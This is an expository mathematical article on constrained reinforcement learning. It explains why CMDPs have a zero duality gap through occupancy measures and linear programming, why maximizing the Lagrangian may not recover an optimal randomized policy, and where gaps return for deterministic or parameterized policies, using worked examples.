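# Strong duality in constrained reinforcement learning and the problem of recovering an optimal policy

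## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what is its Lagrangian?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, there are several rewards, and the agent maximizes the expected total of one while keeping the expected total of each of the others above a threshold that the designer chooses. These problems are usually modeled as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). The usual way to solve a CMDP is to move the constraints into the objective, each weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and then search for the best multipliers. This search is the dual problem.

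Under mild conditions, the optimal value of the dual problem equals the most reward that any policy can earn while satisfying the constraints. But a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal weights may still violate the constraints or earn less reward than they allow.

People easily miss that a zero duality gap does not guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, because it sounds as if it should. For instance, the background section of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) infers guaranteed convergence to the optimal policy from the zero duality gap. It cites *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), which did claim convergence to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers were more careful, writing in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana,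 Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that dual methods do not, in general, converge to optimal policies, even though the gap is zero.

### Policies and returns

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This section needs only MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

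A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the whole history so far and may choose actions at random. A stationary policy uses only the current state s and chooses each action a with probability π(a | s). If each state has an action with probability 1, the policy is deterministic. Otherwise it is randomized.

The discounted return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

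V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, with 0 allowed and 1 excluded. At γ = 0 only the first step counts. The expectation runs over the policy's coin flips, the random transitions and the start state, which comes from a fixed distribution. (Conventions differ here: Calvo-Fullana and colleagues work with the long-run average reward per step.)

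An ordinary MDP, with one reward, always has a deterministic optimal policy. Let Q(s, a) be the most the agent can still expect to collect after taking action a in state s. An agent that randomizes in s gets at best an average of the values Q(s, a), which can't exceed the largest of them. So the agent may as well pick one action with the largest Q(s, a) in each state and always take it, which requires neither randomness nor memory. Randomizing among actions that tie for the largest value is equally good, but never better. The same deterministic policy is optimal for every start distribution, a property that Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls uniform optimality.

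### The constrained problem

A CMDP keeps the states, actions and transitions and has m + 1 reward functions r₀, r₁, …, rₘ in place of one. Each has its own return, V₀(π) up to Vₘ(π). The task is to

maximize V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where the thresholds cᵢ are given numbers. A policy that meets all m constraints is feasible, and P* denotes the largest V₀ among feasible policies. Papers on safety tend to use costs with an upper limit; *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. The difference is only one of sign, since a cost of at most d is a reward (minus the cost) of at least −d.

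Unlike in an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize, and which policy is optimal may depend on where the agent starts. The agent still doesn't need memory, because some stationary policy is optimal whenever the problem is feasible. The proof uses occupancy measures, which are the discounted shares of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Szepesvári also cites a result from Eitan Altman's book on CMDPs that, with m constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most m states.

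### A two-state example

Szepesvári illustrates this with a CMDP small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, L and R, one constraint, and deterministic transitions.

| State | Action | Next state | r₀ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | LEFT | L | 0 | 0 |
| L | RIGHT | R | 1 | −1 |
| R | STAY | R | 1 | 1 |

The two rewards differ only for the step from L to R, where r₀ = 1 and r₁ = −1. The threshold is c₁ = 0, and the discount factor is 0, so only the first action matters. The agent starts in L with probability 3/4 and in R with probability 1/4.

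R offers no choice, so a single number describes any stationary policy: the probability p of LEFT in state L. The agent earns r₀ = 1 if it starts in R, or if it starts in L and goes right. This gives

V₀ = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p) = 1 − 0.75p.

Under r₁ a start in R pays 1 and a move to the right costs 1:

V₁ = 0.25 − 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.5.

The constraint V₁ ≥ 0 holds exactly when p ≥ 2/3. Since V₀ falls as p rises, the best choice is the smallest feasible value, p = 2/3, which gives P* = 1 − 0.75 · 2/3 = 0.5.

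There are only two deterministic policies. Always going right (p = 0) earns V₀ = 1 but is infeasible because V₁ = −0.5. Always going left (p = 1) is feasible, with V₁ = 0.25, and earns V₀ = 0.25. An agent that can't randomize therefore gets at most half the optimal value.

The best p also depends on the start distribution. If the agent starts in L with probability β, the best p is (2β − 1)/β for any β above 1/2. For smaller β the constraint does not bind, so the agent can always go right. The loss from requiring a deterministic policy can also be close to the largest possible. When β is just above 1/2, the optimal policy almost always goes right and earns nearly 1, the maximum for any policy, while the only feasible deterministic policy always goes left and earns about 1/2, the minimum.

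One might still prefer a deterministic policy. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, since it is awkward to tell a customer or a passenger in an autonomous car that a decision was random. But even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard. The proof, which Szepesvári takes from Eugene Feinberg, starts from a graph with N vertices and asks whether some closed route visits each vertex exactly once. The vertices become states, the edges become actions, and each step out of the start vertex gives a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that follows such a route returns to the start every N steps, so its return is exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), and no other deterministic policy has that return. Two constraints, one bounding the return from below and one from above, require it to equal this value. A feasible deterministic policy therefore exists exactly when the graph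 has such a route, and deciding whether it does is a classic NP-complete problem. If the agent may randomize, the feasibility question becomes a system of linear inequalities, which can be solved efficiently.

### Where CMDPs come from, and why designers use them for safety

The theory came from stochastic control, the study of how to control partly random systems, before it was used in machine learning. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, who minimizes one cost subject to bounds on the others. One of the book's examples is controlling a single-server queue. The Lagrangian approach was part of this literature early on. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) developed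 it for models with countably many states. Paternain and colleagues list electric grids, networking, robotics and finance among the later applications.

The constrained form is useful for safety because a designer can directly state a threshold, such as a speed limit or an energy budget, in units that have meaning outside the algorithm. The obvious alternative is to add up the rewards with hand-picked weights. Paternain and colleagues argue that picking these weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, even for an expert, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the final policy's return.

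*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without making unacceptable errors. The paper introduced the tasks that OpenAI released as *Safety Gym* (2019). In *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, the agent incurs a cost when it hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a certain height, touches the ground with the wrong limb or leaves the permitted region, and the total cost has to stay within a budget.

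Ray and colleagues give the example of a robot that should never injure the people around it, but a bound on an expected return is a weaker requirement. In the two-state example, the optimal policy satisfies V₁ ≥ 0. When the agent starts in L, however, it goes right with probability 1/3 and incurs the penalty, so its expected r₁ from L is −1/3. The average is zero only because the agent sometimes starts in R. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) similarly object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. In what follows, "feasible" means feasible on average.

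### The Lagrangian

Give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and add the weighted slack to the objective:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

This is the Lagrangian. It subtracts λᵢ from the objective for each unit by which a policy falls short of the i-th threshold, and adds λᵢ for each unit by which the policy exceeds it.

The Lagrangian is useful because, once λ is fixed, it is an ordinary MDP in disguise. All the returns are expected discounted sums over the same trajectories, so they add up term by term:

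L(π, λ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r₀(sₜ, aₜ) + Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] − Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ

The last sum does not depend on the policy, so maximizing L over policies is the same as solving an MDP with the single reward r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do. It also follows that for every λ some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian. This suggests a difficulty in recovering an optimal policy, since the solution of the two-state example has to randomize.

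In that example, the combined reward is 0 for LEFT, 1 − λ for RIGHT and 1 + λ for STAY. At λ = 0, the constraint does not affect the combined reward, and the best policy always goes right. At λ = 2, going right has a combined reward of −1, and the best policy always goes left.

### The dual function and the duality gap

The dual function d(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies, feasible or not. It is never below the constrained optimum:

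d(λ) ≥ P* for every λ ≥ 0.

This is weak duality. If π is feasible, every term λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ) is at least zero, so d(λ) ≥ L(π, λ) ≥ V₀(π), and choosing an optimal feasible π gives d(λ) ≥ P*. The proof doesn't use any properties of MDPs, so it holds for any constrained maximization problem. In the two-state example, d(0) = 1 and d(2) = 0.75, both above P* = 0.5.

Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on P*, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one, D* = min d(λ) over λ ≥ 0. The dual is much easier to work with than the original problem because it is convex and has only m unknowns, one per constraint, however many states there are. It is convex because the Lagrangian is linear in λ for a fixed policy, and d is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. However, each evaluation of d requires solving an MDP.

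The duality gap is the difference D* − P*, and strong duality means that it is zero. Another way to see what is at stake is to write both problems with the same function. If λ gets to respond to the policy, the smallest value of L(π, λ) over λ ≥ 0 is V₀(π) when π is feasible and minus infinity when it is not, because the penalty on a violated constraint can grow without limit. Maximizing over π then gives back the original problem:

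P* = max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ)

D* = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ)

Papers use both forms. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, introduce the CMDP with the maximum outside, whereas *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* puts the minimum outside and calls the result equivalent to the constrained problem. When the duality gap is zero, the two forms have the same value, but a policy that solves the inner maximization in the second form may not solve the first. In the second form, the policy is chosen for a fixed λ, which does not increase if the policy violates the constraint.

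A problem that is not concave can have a positive duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for CMDPs if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy π has Vᵢ(π) > cᵢ for every constraint i. The two-state example satisfies Slater's condition because always going left gives V₁ = 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0. Some safety requirements violate it. Szepesvári notes that a designer can forbid certain states by setting the reward to −1 in those states and 0 everywhere else, with a threshold of 0. Slater's condition then fails because no policy can have a return above 0.

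In the two-state example, the dual function is minimized at λ* = 1, where d(1) = 0.5 and the duality gap is zero. At this λ, LEFT and RIGHT have the same combined reward, so always going right maximizes the Lagrangian just as well as p = 2/3 does, even though it breaks the constraint.

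## Why is the duality gap zero although the problem is not concave in the policy?

A CMDP has no duality gap because a change of variables turns it into a linear problem. A policy's return is not concave in its action probabilities, but it is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set.

### The return is not concave in the policy

The two-state example is too simple to show how the returns can fail to be concave in the policy. At γ = 0 only the first action affects the returns, so both are linear in p. When two successive actions matter, the returns depend on the product of their probabilities.

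Take a chain with states 1 and 2 and actions a and b. The agent starts in state 1, where b ends the episode without reward and a leads to state 2. In state 2 both actions end the episode, and a earns a reward of 1. So the agent has to choose a twice to earn anything. An episode has at most two steps, so the chain needs no discounting.

A policy that chooses a with probability x in each step has return x², so "always a" has return 1 and "always b" has return 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives x = 1/2, and the return of that policy is 1/4, which is less than 1/2, the average of the two returns. The return is therefore not concave in the policy, and the standard result that concave problems have no gap under Slater's condition does not apply to the problem in this form.

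The agent can still earn 1/2 on average by tossing a coin before the episode to choose between "always a" and "always b". Averaging the two policies' action probabilities does worse because it gives their choices in state 2 equal weight, even though "always b" never reaches state 2.

### Occupancy measures

Averaging occupancy measures avoids this problem, because it weights each policy's choice in a state by how often that policy visits the state. The occupancy measure of a policy is

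ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Every return is a weighted sum of these entries:

Vᵢ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ν(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), summed over all s and a.

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the time an agent spends in a state has to match how often it arrives there. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) for the transition probabilities, and ν(s) for the sum of ν(s, a) over the actions. Then every policy, with or without memory, satisfies the flow constraints

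ν(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

where the sum runs over all s′ and a′. The right-hand side adds up the starts in s and the discounted arrivals from every state.

Conversely, every nonnegative solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, namely

π(a | s) = ν(s, a)/ν(s).

If ν(s) = 0, the agent never visits s, so π can choose any action there. Szepesvári gives the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Substituting ν(s′, a′) = ν(s′) π(a′ | s′) into the flow constraints leaves linear equations in ν(s) alone. For γ < 1, their only solution is the share of time that π spends in each state. Multiplying by π(a | s) gives back ν(s, a). An agent in a CMDP therefore doesn't need memory, because for any policy that uses the history, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and hence the same returns.

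Because the flow constraints are linear, the average of two solutions is again a solution. In the two-step chain, which has no discounting, ν(s, a) is simply the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

| Policy | ν(1, a) | ν(1, b) | ν(2, a) | ν(2, b) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
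| Average of the action probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Applying the formula for π to the third row gives the stationary policy with π(a | 1) = 1/2 and π(a | 2) = (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. It earns 1/2, as much as the agent that tosses a coin before the episode, but it doesn't need to remember the outcome of a toss.

### The CMDP as a linear program

With ν as the unknown, the CMDP becomes

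maximize (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ν(s, a) r₀(s, a)

subject to (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ν(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

together with the flow constraints and ν(s, a) ≥ 0. The objective and all the constraints are linear in ν, so this is a linear program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same contrast: policy optimization is nonconvex in the policy's parameters and linear in occupancy space. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the change of variables as replacing a dynamic problem with a static one. Instead of choosing actions one after another, one picks a single point from a fixed convex set.

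A linear program that is feasible and bounded has the same optimal value as its dual. This settles the matter for finite CMDPs, as long as the dual of the linear program is the same problem as minimizing d(λ). *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out the dual program, which in the notation used here is

minimize Σ μ(s) W(s) − Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ over W and λ ≥ 0

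subject to W(s) ≥ r₀(s, a) + Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a.

For a fixed λ, the inequalities force W(s) to be at least the maximum return from s under the combined reward r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ. The objective is smallest when W equals this maximum return, and its value is then d(λ). Minimizing over λ as well gives D*, so the two dual problems have the same optimal value.

This argument doesn't use Slater's condition. A finite CMDP that forbids certain states, so that no policy has any slack, still has a zero gap if it is feasible. However, its optimal multipliers are no longer bounded. With a single constraint and no slack, V₁(π) − c₁ is at most zero for every policy, so raising λ can never raise the Lagrangian, and every λ above an optimal one is also optimal.

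One could also solve the linear program directly and compute an optimal policy from its solution using the formula for π. This requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving for one variable per state-action pair. Szepesvári notes that maintaining an occupancy measure over the states is usually problematic, and this is a good reason to work with the Lagrangian instead.

### The proof of Paternain and colleagues

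Paternain and colleagues prove the theorem for states and actions that range over compact (closed and bounded) sets of real vectors, so that the sums above become integrals. Their proof studies how the optimal value changes when the thresholds move. Define the perturbation function

P(ξ) = the largest V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ + ξᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

A positive ξᵢ tightens the i-th constraint and a negative one loosens it. Setting ξ = 0 gives the original problem, so P(0) = P*.

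The main step is to show that P is concave. Take two perturbations ξ¹ and ξ² and a weight α between 0 and 1. If either problem is infeasible, its value is minus infinity and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for the two problems, with occupancy measures ν₁ and ν₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy π has the occupancy measure α ν₁ + (1 − α) ν₂. Since returns are linear in the occupancy measure,

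V₀(π) = α P(ξ¹) + (1 − α) P(ξ²), and

Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ + α ξᵢ¹ + (1 − α) ξᵢ² for every i.

So π is feasible for the perturbation α ξ¹ + (1 − α) ξ², and the optimal value there is at least V₀(π):

P(α ξ¹ + (1 − α) ξ²) ≥ α P(ξ¹) + (1 − α) P(ξ²).

This is concavity. In the two-step chain, the equation for V₀ would not have held if we had averaged the action probabilities, because that gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

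Paternain and colleagues then apply a general result, which they attribute to Fenchel and Moreau: if the perturbation function is concave and Slater's condition holds, the gap is zero. The reason is geometric. By Slater's condition the problem stays feasible when all the thresholds rise a little, so P is finite on both sides of ξ = 0. A concave function has a supporting line (with several constraints, a plane) at such a point, which touches the graph there and lies nowhere below it. Call its downward slopes λᵢ*. Then

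P(ξ) ≤ P* − Σᵢ λᵢ* ξᵢ for every ξ.

The slopes λᵢ* are nonnegative because tightening a constraint can't raise the optimal value. Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and set ξᵢ = Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ. The policy satisfies the thresholds cᵢ + ξᵢ exactly, so V₀(π) ≤ P(ξ), and therefore

V₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ* (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ) ≤ P*.

The left-hand side is L(π, λ*). Since the bound holds for every policy, d(λ*) ≤ P*. Weak duality gives d(λ*) ≥ P*, so d(λ*) = P* and the gap is zero.

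The proof also shows that λ* measures how steeply the optimal value changes with the threshold. Tightening the i-th threshold by a small amount ε lowers the optimal main return by at least λᵢ* ε, and loosening it by ε raises that return by at most λᵢ* ε.

The argument needs a convex set of occupancy measures and an objective that is concave on it, but not necessarily linear. Lu and colleagues use this in a CMDP where they add a regularization term, a function of the occupancy measure, to the main return. Their problem is a concave maximization with linear constraints rather than a linear program, and the duality gap is again zero under Slater's condition.

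### Earlier results, and what the 2019 paper added

Strong duality was already a standard result for finite CMDPs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) calls it widely known and credits Altman's 1999 book, then shows that it can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. For countably many states, Altman proved in a 1998 paper that the linear program and its dual have the same value under suitable conditions. His result includes discounted cost as a special case.

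The proof relies on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. Paternain and colleagues take this result from a theorem in Borkar (1988), *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, rather than proving it. Borkar's paper recast control as optimization over a compact convex set of measures.

Earlier work also covered continuous states and actions. Kurano, Nakagami and Huang proved a saddle-point theorem for the Lagrangian of a CMDP with compact state and action spaces and long-run average rewards. A saddle point is a policy and a multiplier such that the policy maximizes the Lagrangian at that multiplier and the multiplier minimizes it at that policy. If a saddle point exists, the duality gap is zero. *The Linear Programming Approach*, a handbook chapter, cites several other works on linear programs for constrained MDPs, including one by Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández.

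So the zero-gap theorem added less than the title of the 2019 paper suggests. Paternain and colleagues gave a short proof of the result for the discounted problem, which reinforcement learning researchers were already trying to solve with primal-dual algorithms that update the policy and the multipliers together. More of what was new is in their second theorem, which bounds the gap when the policy is a parameterized function such as a neural network.

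The result was also tested on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges from left to right. The shortest path uses an unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with probability 99%. For each λ, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds an exact maximizer of the Lagrangian. With exact maximization, the measured gap effectively vanished as λ improved. When a single policy-gradient step replaced it, the gap shrank more slowly. This experiment tests the optimal values on one small problem, not whether maximizing the Lagrangian yields an optimal policy in general.

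### How large the optimal multiplier can be

Strong duality also limits the size of λ*. Let π† be a policy that exceeds every threshold by at least C > 0. Since d(λ*) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies,

P* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π†, λ*) ≥ V₀(π†) + C Σᵢ λᵢ*.

Rearranging, and writing λ* for the single multiplier when there is only one constraint, gives

λ* ≤ (P* − V₀(π†))/C.

With several constraints, the same bound holds for the sum of the multipliers. The policy π† shows that raising the threshold by C lowers the perturbation function P by at most P* − V₀(π†), so the right-hand side of the bound is at least the average rate at which P falls between 0 and C. Because P is concave, it falls no faster at 0 than it does on average over this interval.

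The bound limits the range in which algorithms have to search for λ*. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards between 0 and 1, for which P* − V₀(π†) is at most 1/(1 − γ). This gives λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)C), and the paper's algorithm keeps its multiplier between 0 and twice this value. The range grows as the slack C shrinks. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and a slack of 0.1 gives a bound of 1,000 on λ*.

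### The two-state example, solved from both sides

In the two-state example, V₀ = 1 − 0.75p and V₁ = 0.75p − 0.5, with a threshold of 0. If the threshold moves to ξ, the constraint becomes 0.75p ≥ 0.5 + ξ. The best policy satisfies it with equality, so

P(ξ) = 1 − (0.5 + ξ) = 0.5 − ξ

for ξ between −0.5 and 0.25. Below −0.5 the agent can always go right and earn 1, and above 0.25 even always going left is infeasible. The slope at ξ = 0 is −1, so λ* = 1: each unit of V₁ costs one unit of V₀. Because the slope is the same along the whole segment, λ* = 1 is optimal for every threshold strictly between −0.5 and 0.25.

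The dual function gives the same answer. The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 1 − 0.75p + λ(0.75p − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5λ + 0.75p(λ − 1).

If λ < 1, the last term is largest at p = 0, and if λ > 1, it is largest at p = 1. Hence

d(λ) = max(1 − 0.5λ, 0.25 + 0.25λ).

The falling line belongs to the policy that always goes right, and the rising line to the policy that always goes left. They cross where 0.75 = 0.75λ, so λ* = 1. The value there is D* = 0.5, which equals P*, so the duality gap is zero.

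For the multiplier bound, we take π† to be the policy that always goes left. It has V₁ = 0.25, so C = 0.25, and its return is V₀ = 0.25. The bound is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = 1, which equals λ*. The bound is also tight for every other policy with slack, because each one maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 1, which makes the first inequality in the derivation an equality. The cruder bound 1/((1 − γ)C), which doesn't use the return of π†, gives 4.

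### Average rewards and partial observability

These proofs rely on discounting. In the discounted flow constraints, the term (1 − γ) μ(s) ties the occupancy measure to the start distribution. If the return is the long-run average reward per step, this term disappears, and a solution of the flow constraints may not be the occupancy measure of any stationary policy.

Consider two states in which the agent can either stay or switch to the other state, starting in state 1. One stationary policy stays in state 1 forever. Another switches to state 2 and stays there forever, so in the long-run average the agent spends all its time staying in state 2. The average of the two occupancy measures puts half the time on staying in each state and none on switching. It satisfies the flow constraints, but the formula for π gives the policy "always stay", which never leaves state 1. The set of occupancy measures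 of stationary policies is therefore not convex.

The average-reward case thus needs an assumption about how the states connect. The classical assumption is that the MDP is unichain, meaning that each stationary policy leads the agent into a single closed group of states, wherever it starts. The occupancy measures then form a convex polytope, and the linear program works as before. The stay-or-switch example is not unichain, because each state is its own closed group under "always stay".

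In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove strong duality under the weaker assumption that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that some stationary policy keeps visiting all the states, except for those that the agent eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. The stay-or-switch example qualifies. They show that the occupancy measures of stationary policies then include every corner of the polytope and every point in its interior, so only some boundary points are missing. Interior points come arbitrarily close to the missing ones, so the constrained optimum has the same value as the linear program. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and has a maximum at a corner, so the dual function is also the same as the linear program's. Linear programming duality then gives a zero gap for any feasible problem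 with finitely many states and actions. Slater's condition is needed only to bound the multiplier.

There may still be no stationary policy that attains the optimal value. Suppose that r₀ is 1 for staying in state 1, r₁ is 1 for staying in state 2, both are 0 otherwise, and the average of r₁ must be at least 1/2. Stationary policies that rarely switch states can satisfy the constraint and bring the average of r₀ arbitrarily close to 1/2, but none reaches 1/2. In multichain MDPs, where there may be no policy that connects the states, Yu and colleagues consider it unclear whether strong duality holds over stationary policies.

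Under partial observability, the agent sees only noisy observations of the state, and its best action may depend on everything it has observed and done so far. Zaccaria and colleagues approximate this problem by a finite CMDP whose states are windows of the most recent observations and actions. They use the linear program above to prove strong duality and the multiplier bound for this approximating CMDP. Their lemma requires the original problem to have more slack than the approximation error can remove. That error shrinks geometrically with the length of the window if the influence of old observations on the agent's beliefs about the current state fades at a steady rate.

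## When does a duality gap return?

The zero-gap proof requires that, for any two policies and any weight α, some third policy has returns equal to the α-weighted average of theirs. This makes the perturbation function P(ξ) concave. The property can fail if the agent can use only some policies, for example because designers insist on deterministic ones or because a neural network cannot represent them all. It can also fail if the returns are no longer linear in a single occupancy measure, which can happen when the transition probabilities are uncertain, as they often are in practice.

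The graph of P also shows how large the gap is. Suppose there is one constraint, and a line h − λξ with λ ≥ 0 lies on or above the graph everywhere. Every policy then satisfies V₀(π) ≤ h − λ(V₁(π) − c₁), or equivalently L(π, λ) ≤ h. So the lowest such line with slope −λ has height d(λ) at ξ = 0, and D* is the smallest such height over all λ ≥ 0. In the zero-gap proof, the line that attains D* touches the graph at ξ = 0. If the graph lies below that line at ξ = 0, the vertical distance between them there is the duality gap.

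### Deterministic policies

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies leaves the dual function d(λ) unchanged, because for every λ some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian even when randomized policies are allowed. In the two-state example, D* therefore stays at 0.5, but the only feasible deterministic policy always goes left and earns 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.25.

The proof fails at the step that turns an average of two occupancy measures into a policy. The average still belongs to some policy, but usually to a randomized one. The perturbation function for deterministic policies is therefore a staircase:

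| Threshold ξ | Best deterministic policy | Its V₀ | Best V₀ with randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most −0.5 | always right | 1 | 1 |
| above −0.5, at most 0.25 | always left | 0.25 | 0.5 − ξ |
| above 0.25 | none feasible | – | – |

The last column gives the lowest concave function above the staircase, so the gap on the middle step is (0.5 − ξ) − 0.25 = 0.25 − ξ. Just above ξ = −0.5, where always going right narrowly misses the threshold, the gap is almost 0.75. It shrinks to zero at ξ = 0.25, where even a randomizing agent must always go left.

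The gap is just as sensitive to the start distribution. If the agent starts in L with probability β, the gap is 1 − β when β > 1/2 and zero otherwise, so a tiny change in β can raise it from zero to almost 1/2.

The gap can even be infinite, because D* can be finite when no deterministic policy is feasible. In the NP-hardness proof from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a deterministic policy is feasible only if it follows a closed route through all the vertices of a graph, which gives it exactly the required return. Suppose the graph has no such route, but one policy gets back to the start sooner and another never does. The first has a higher return than required and the second a lower one, so a randomized policy can achieve exactly the required return, and D* is finite. Deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, while D* comes from a linear program,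 so we can't expect to decide this by solving the dual problem.

D* is still an upper bound on the return of any feasible deterministic policy. A designer who wants a deterministic policy for accountability can compare its return with D* to see the most that randomization could add.

### Policies with a limited number of parameters

A neural network represents a policy π_θ with parameters θ. The policies it can represent usually don't have a convex set of occupancy measures, so the proof again fails at the averaging step. But if the network can closely approximate every policy, it can also approximate the missing averages, and the gap should be small. The second theorem of Paternain and colleagues makes this precise.

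They call a parameterization ε-universal if for every policy π there is a θ such that

Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

This distance is 0 if the two policies agree in s and 2 if they never choose the same action. A softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair is ε-universal for every ε > 0, because it can represent all policies that give each action a positive probability. Deterministic policies with two actions per state are only 1-universal, since a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 is at distance 1 from both deterministic choices.

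Small errors in the action probabilities could add up over an infinite horizon, because an agent that chooses a different action may reach different states from then on. A lemma in the paper limits the damage. Let eₜ be the total difference between the two policies' state-action distributions at time t. The difference at time t comes from the states, which contribute at most eₜ₋₁, and from the choice of action, which contributes at most ε. So eₜ grows by at most ε per step and is at most (t + 1)ε. Discounting and adding up gives

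Σ |ν(s, a) − ν_θ(s, a)| ≤ (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) ε = ε/(1 − γ).

To get from occupancy measures to returns, suppose that all rewards lie between −B and B. The return is 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of ν(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), so this step brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ):

|Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_θ)| ≤ Bκ, where κ = ε/(1 − γ)².

The rest of the argument tightens the constraints and then approximates. Raise every threshold by Bκ and let π be an optimal policy for the tightened problem. Some π_θ has returns within Bκ of those of π, so it still satisfies the original thresholds, and it loses at most Bκ of the main return. The tightening itself also costs something. If λ^ε denotes the optimal multipliers of the tightened problem, the supporting plane of P at the tightened thresholds shows that this cost is at most Bκ Σᵢ λᵢ^ε. Write P_θ* for the best main return of a feasible parameterized policy and D_θ* for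 the minimum of the dual function when only parameterized policies are allowed. Then

P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P_θ* ≥ P* − (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ^ε) Bκ.

The first inequality holds because a maximum over fewer policies can't be larger, so D_θ* ≤ D* = P*. The second follows from weak duality. The duality gap of the parameterized problem is therefore at most (1 + Σᵢ λᵢ^ε) Bκ. This bound requires some slack in the tightened problem. If Bκ exceeds the slack of every policy, the tightened problem is infeasible and the argument gives no bound.

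Paternain and colleagues state the lower bound only for D_θ* and derive it by comparing the two dual functions. Their bound has ε/(1 − γ) instead of ε/(1 − γ)² because they omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in their appendix when they write the Lagrangian as a sum over the occupancy measure. Their bound is correct for normalized returns (1 − γ)V with thresholds scaled the same way, but it is too small for the returns as their paper defines them.

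A simple example shows that the missing factor matters. The agent earns 1 per step in a good state. Action a keeps it there, and action b moves it permanently to a state with no reward. Suppose the parameterized policies choose b with probability at least ε/2, which makes them ε-universal, and the constraint is loose enough that its multiplier is zero. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the optimal return is 100, and the best parameterized policy earns 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.9995), or about 95.3. The loss of about 4.7 exceeds the published bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 10.

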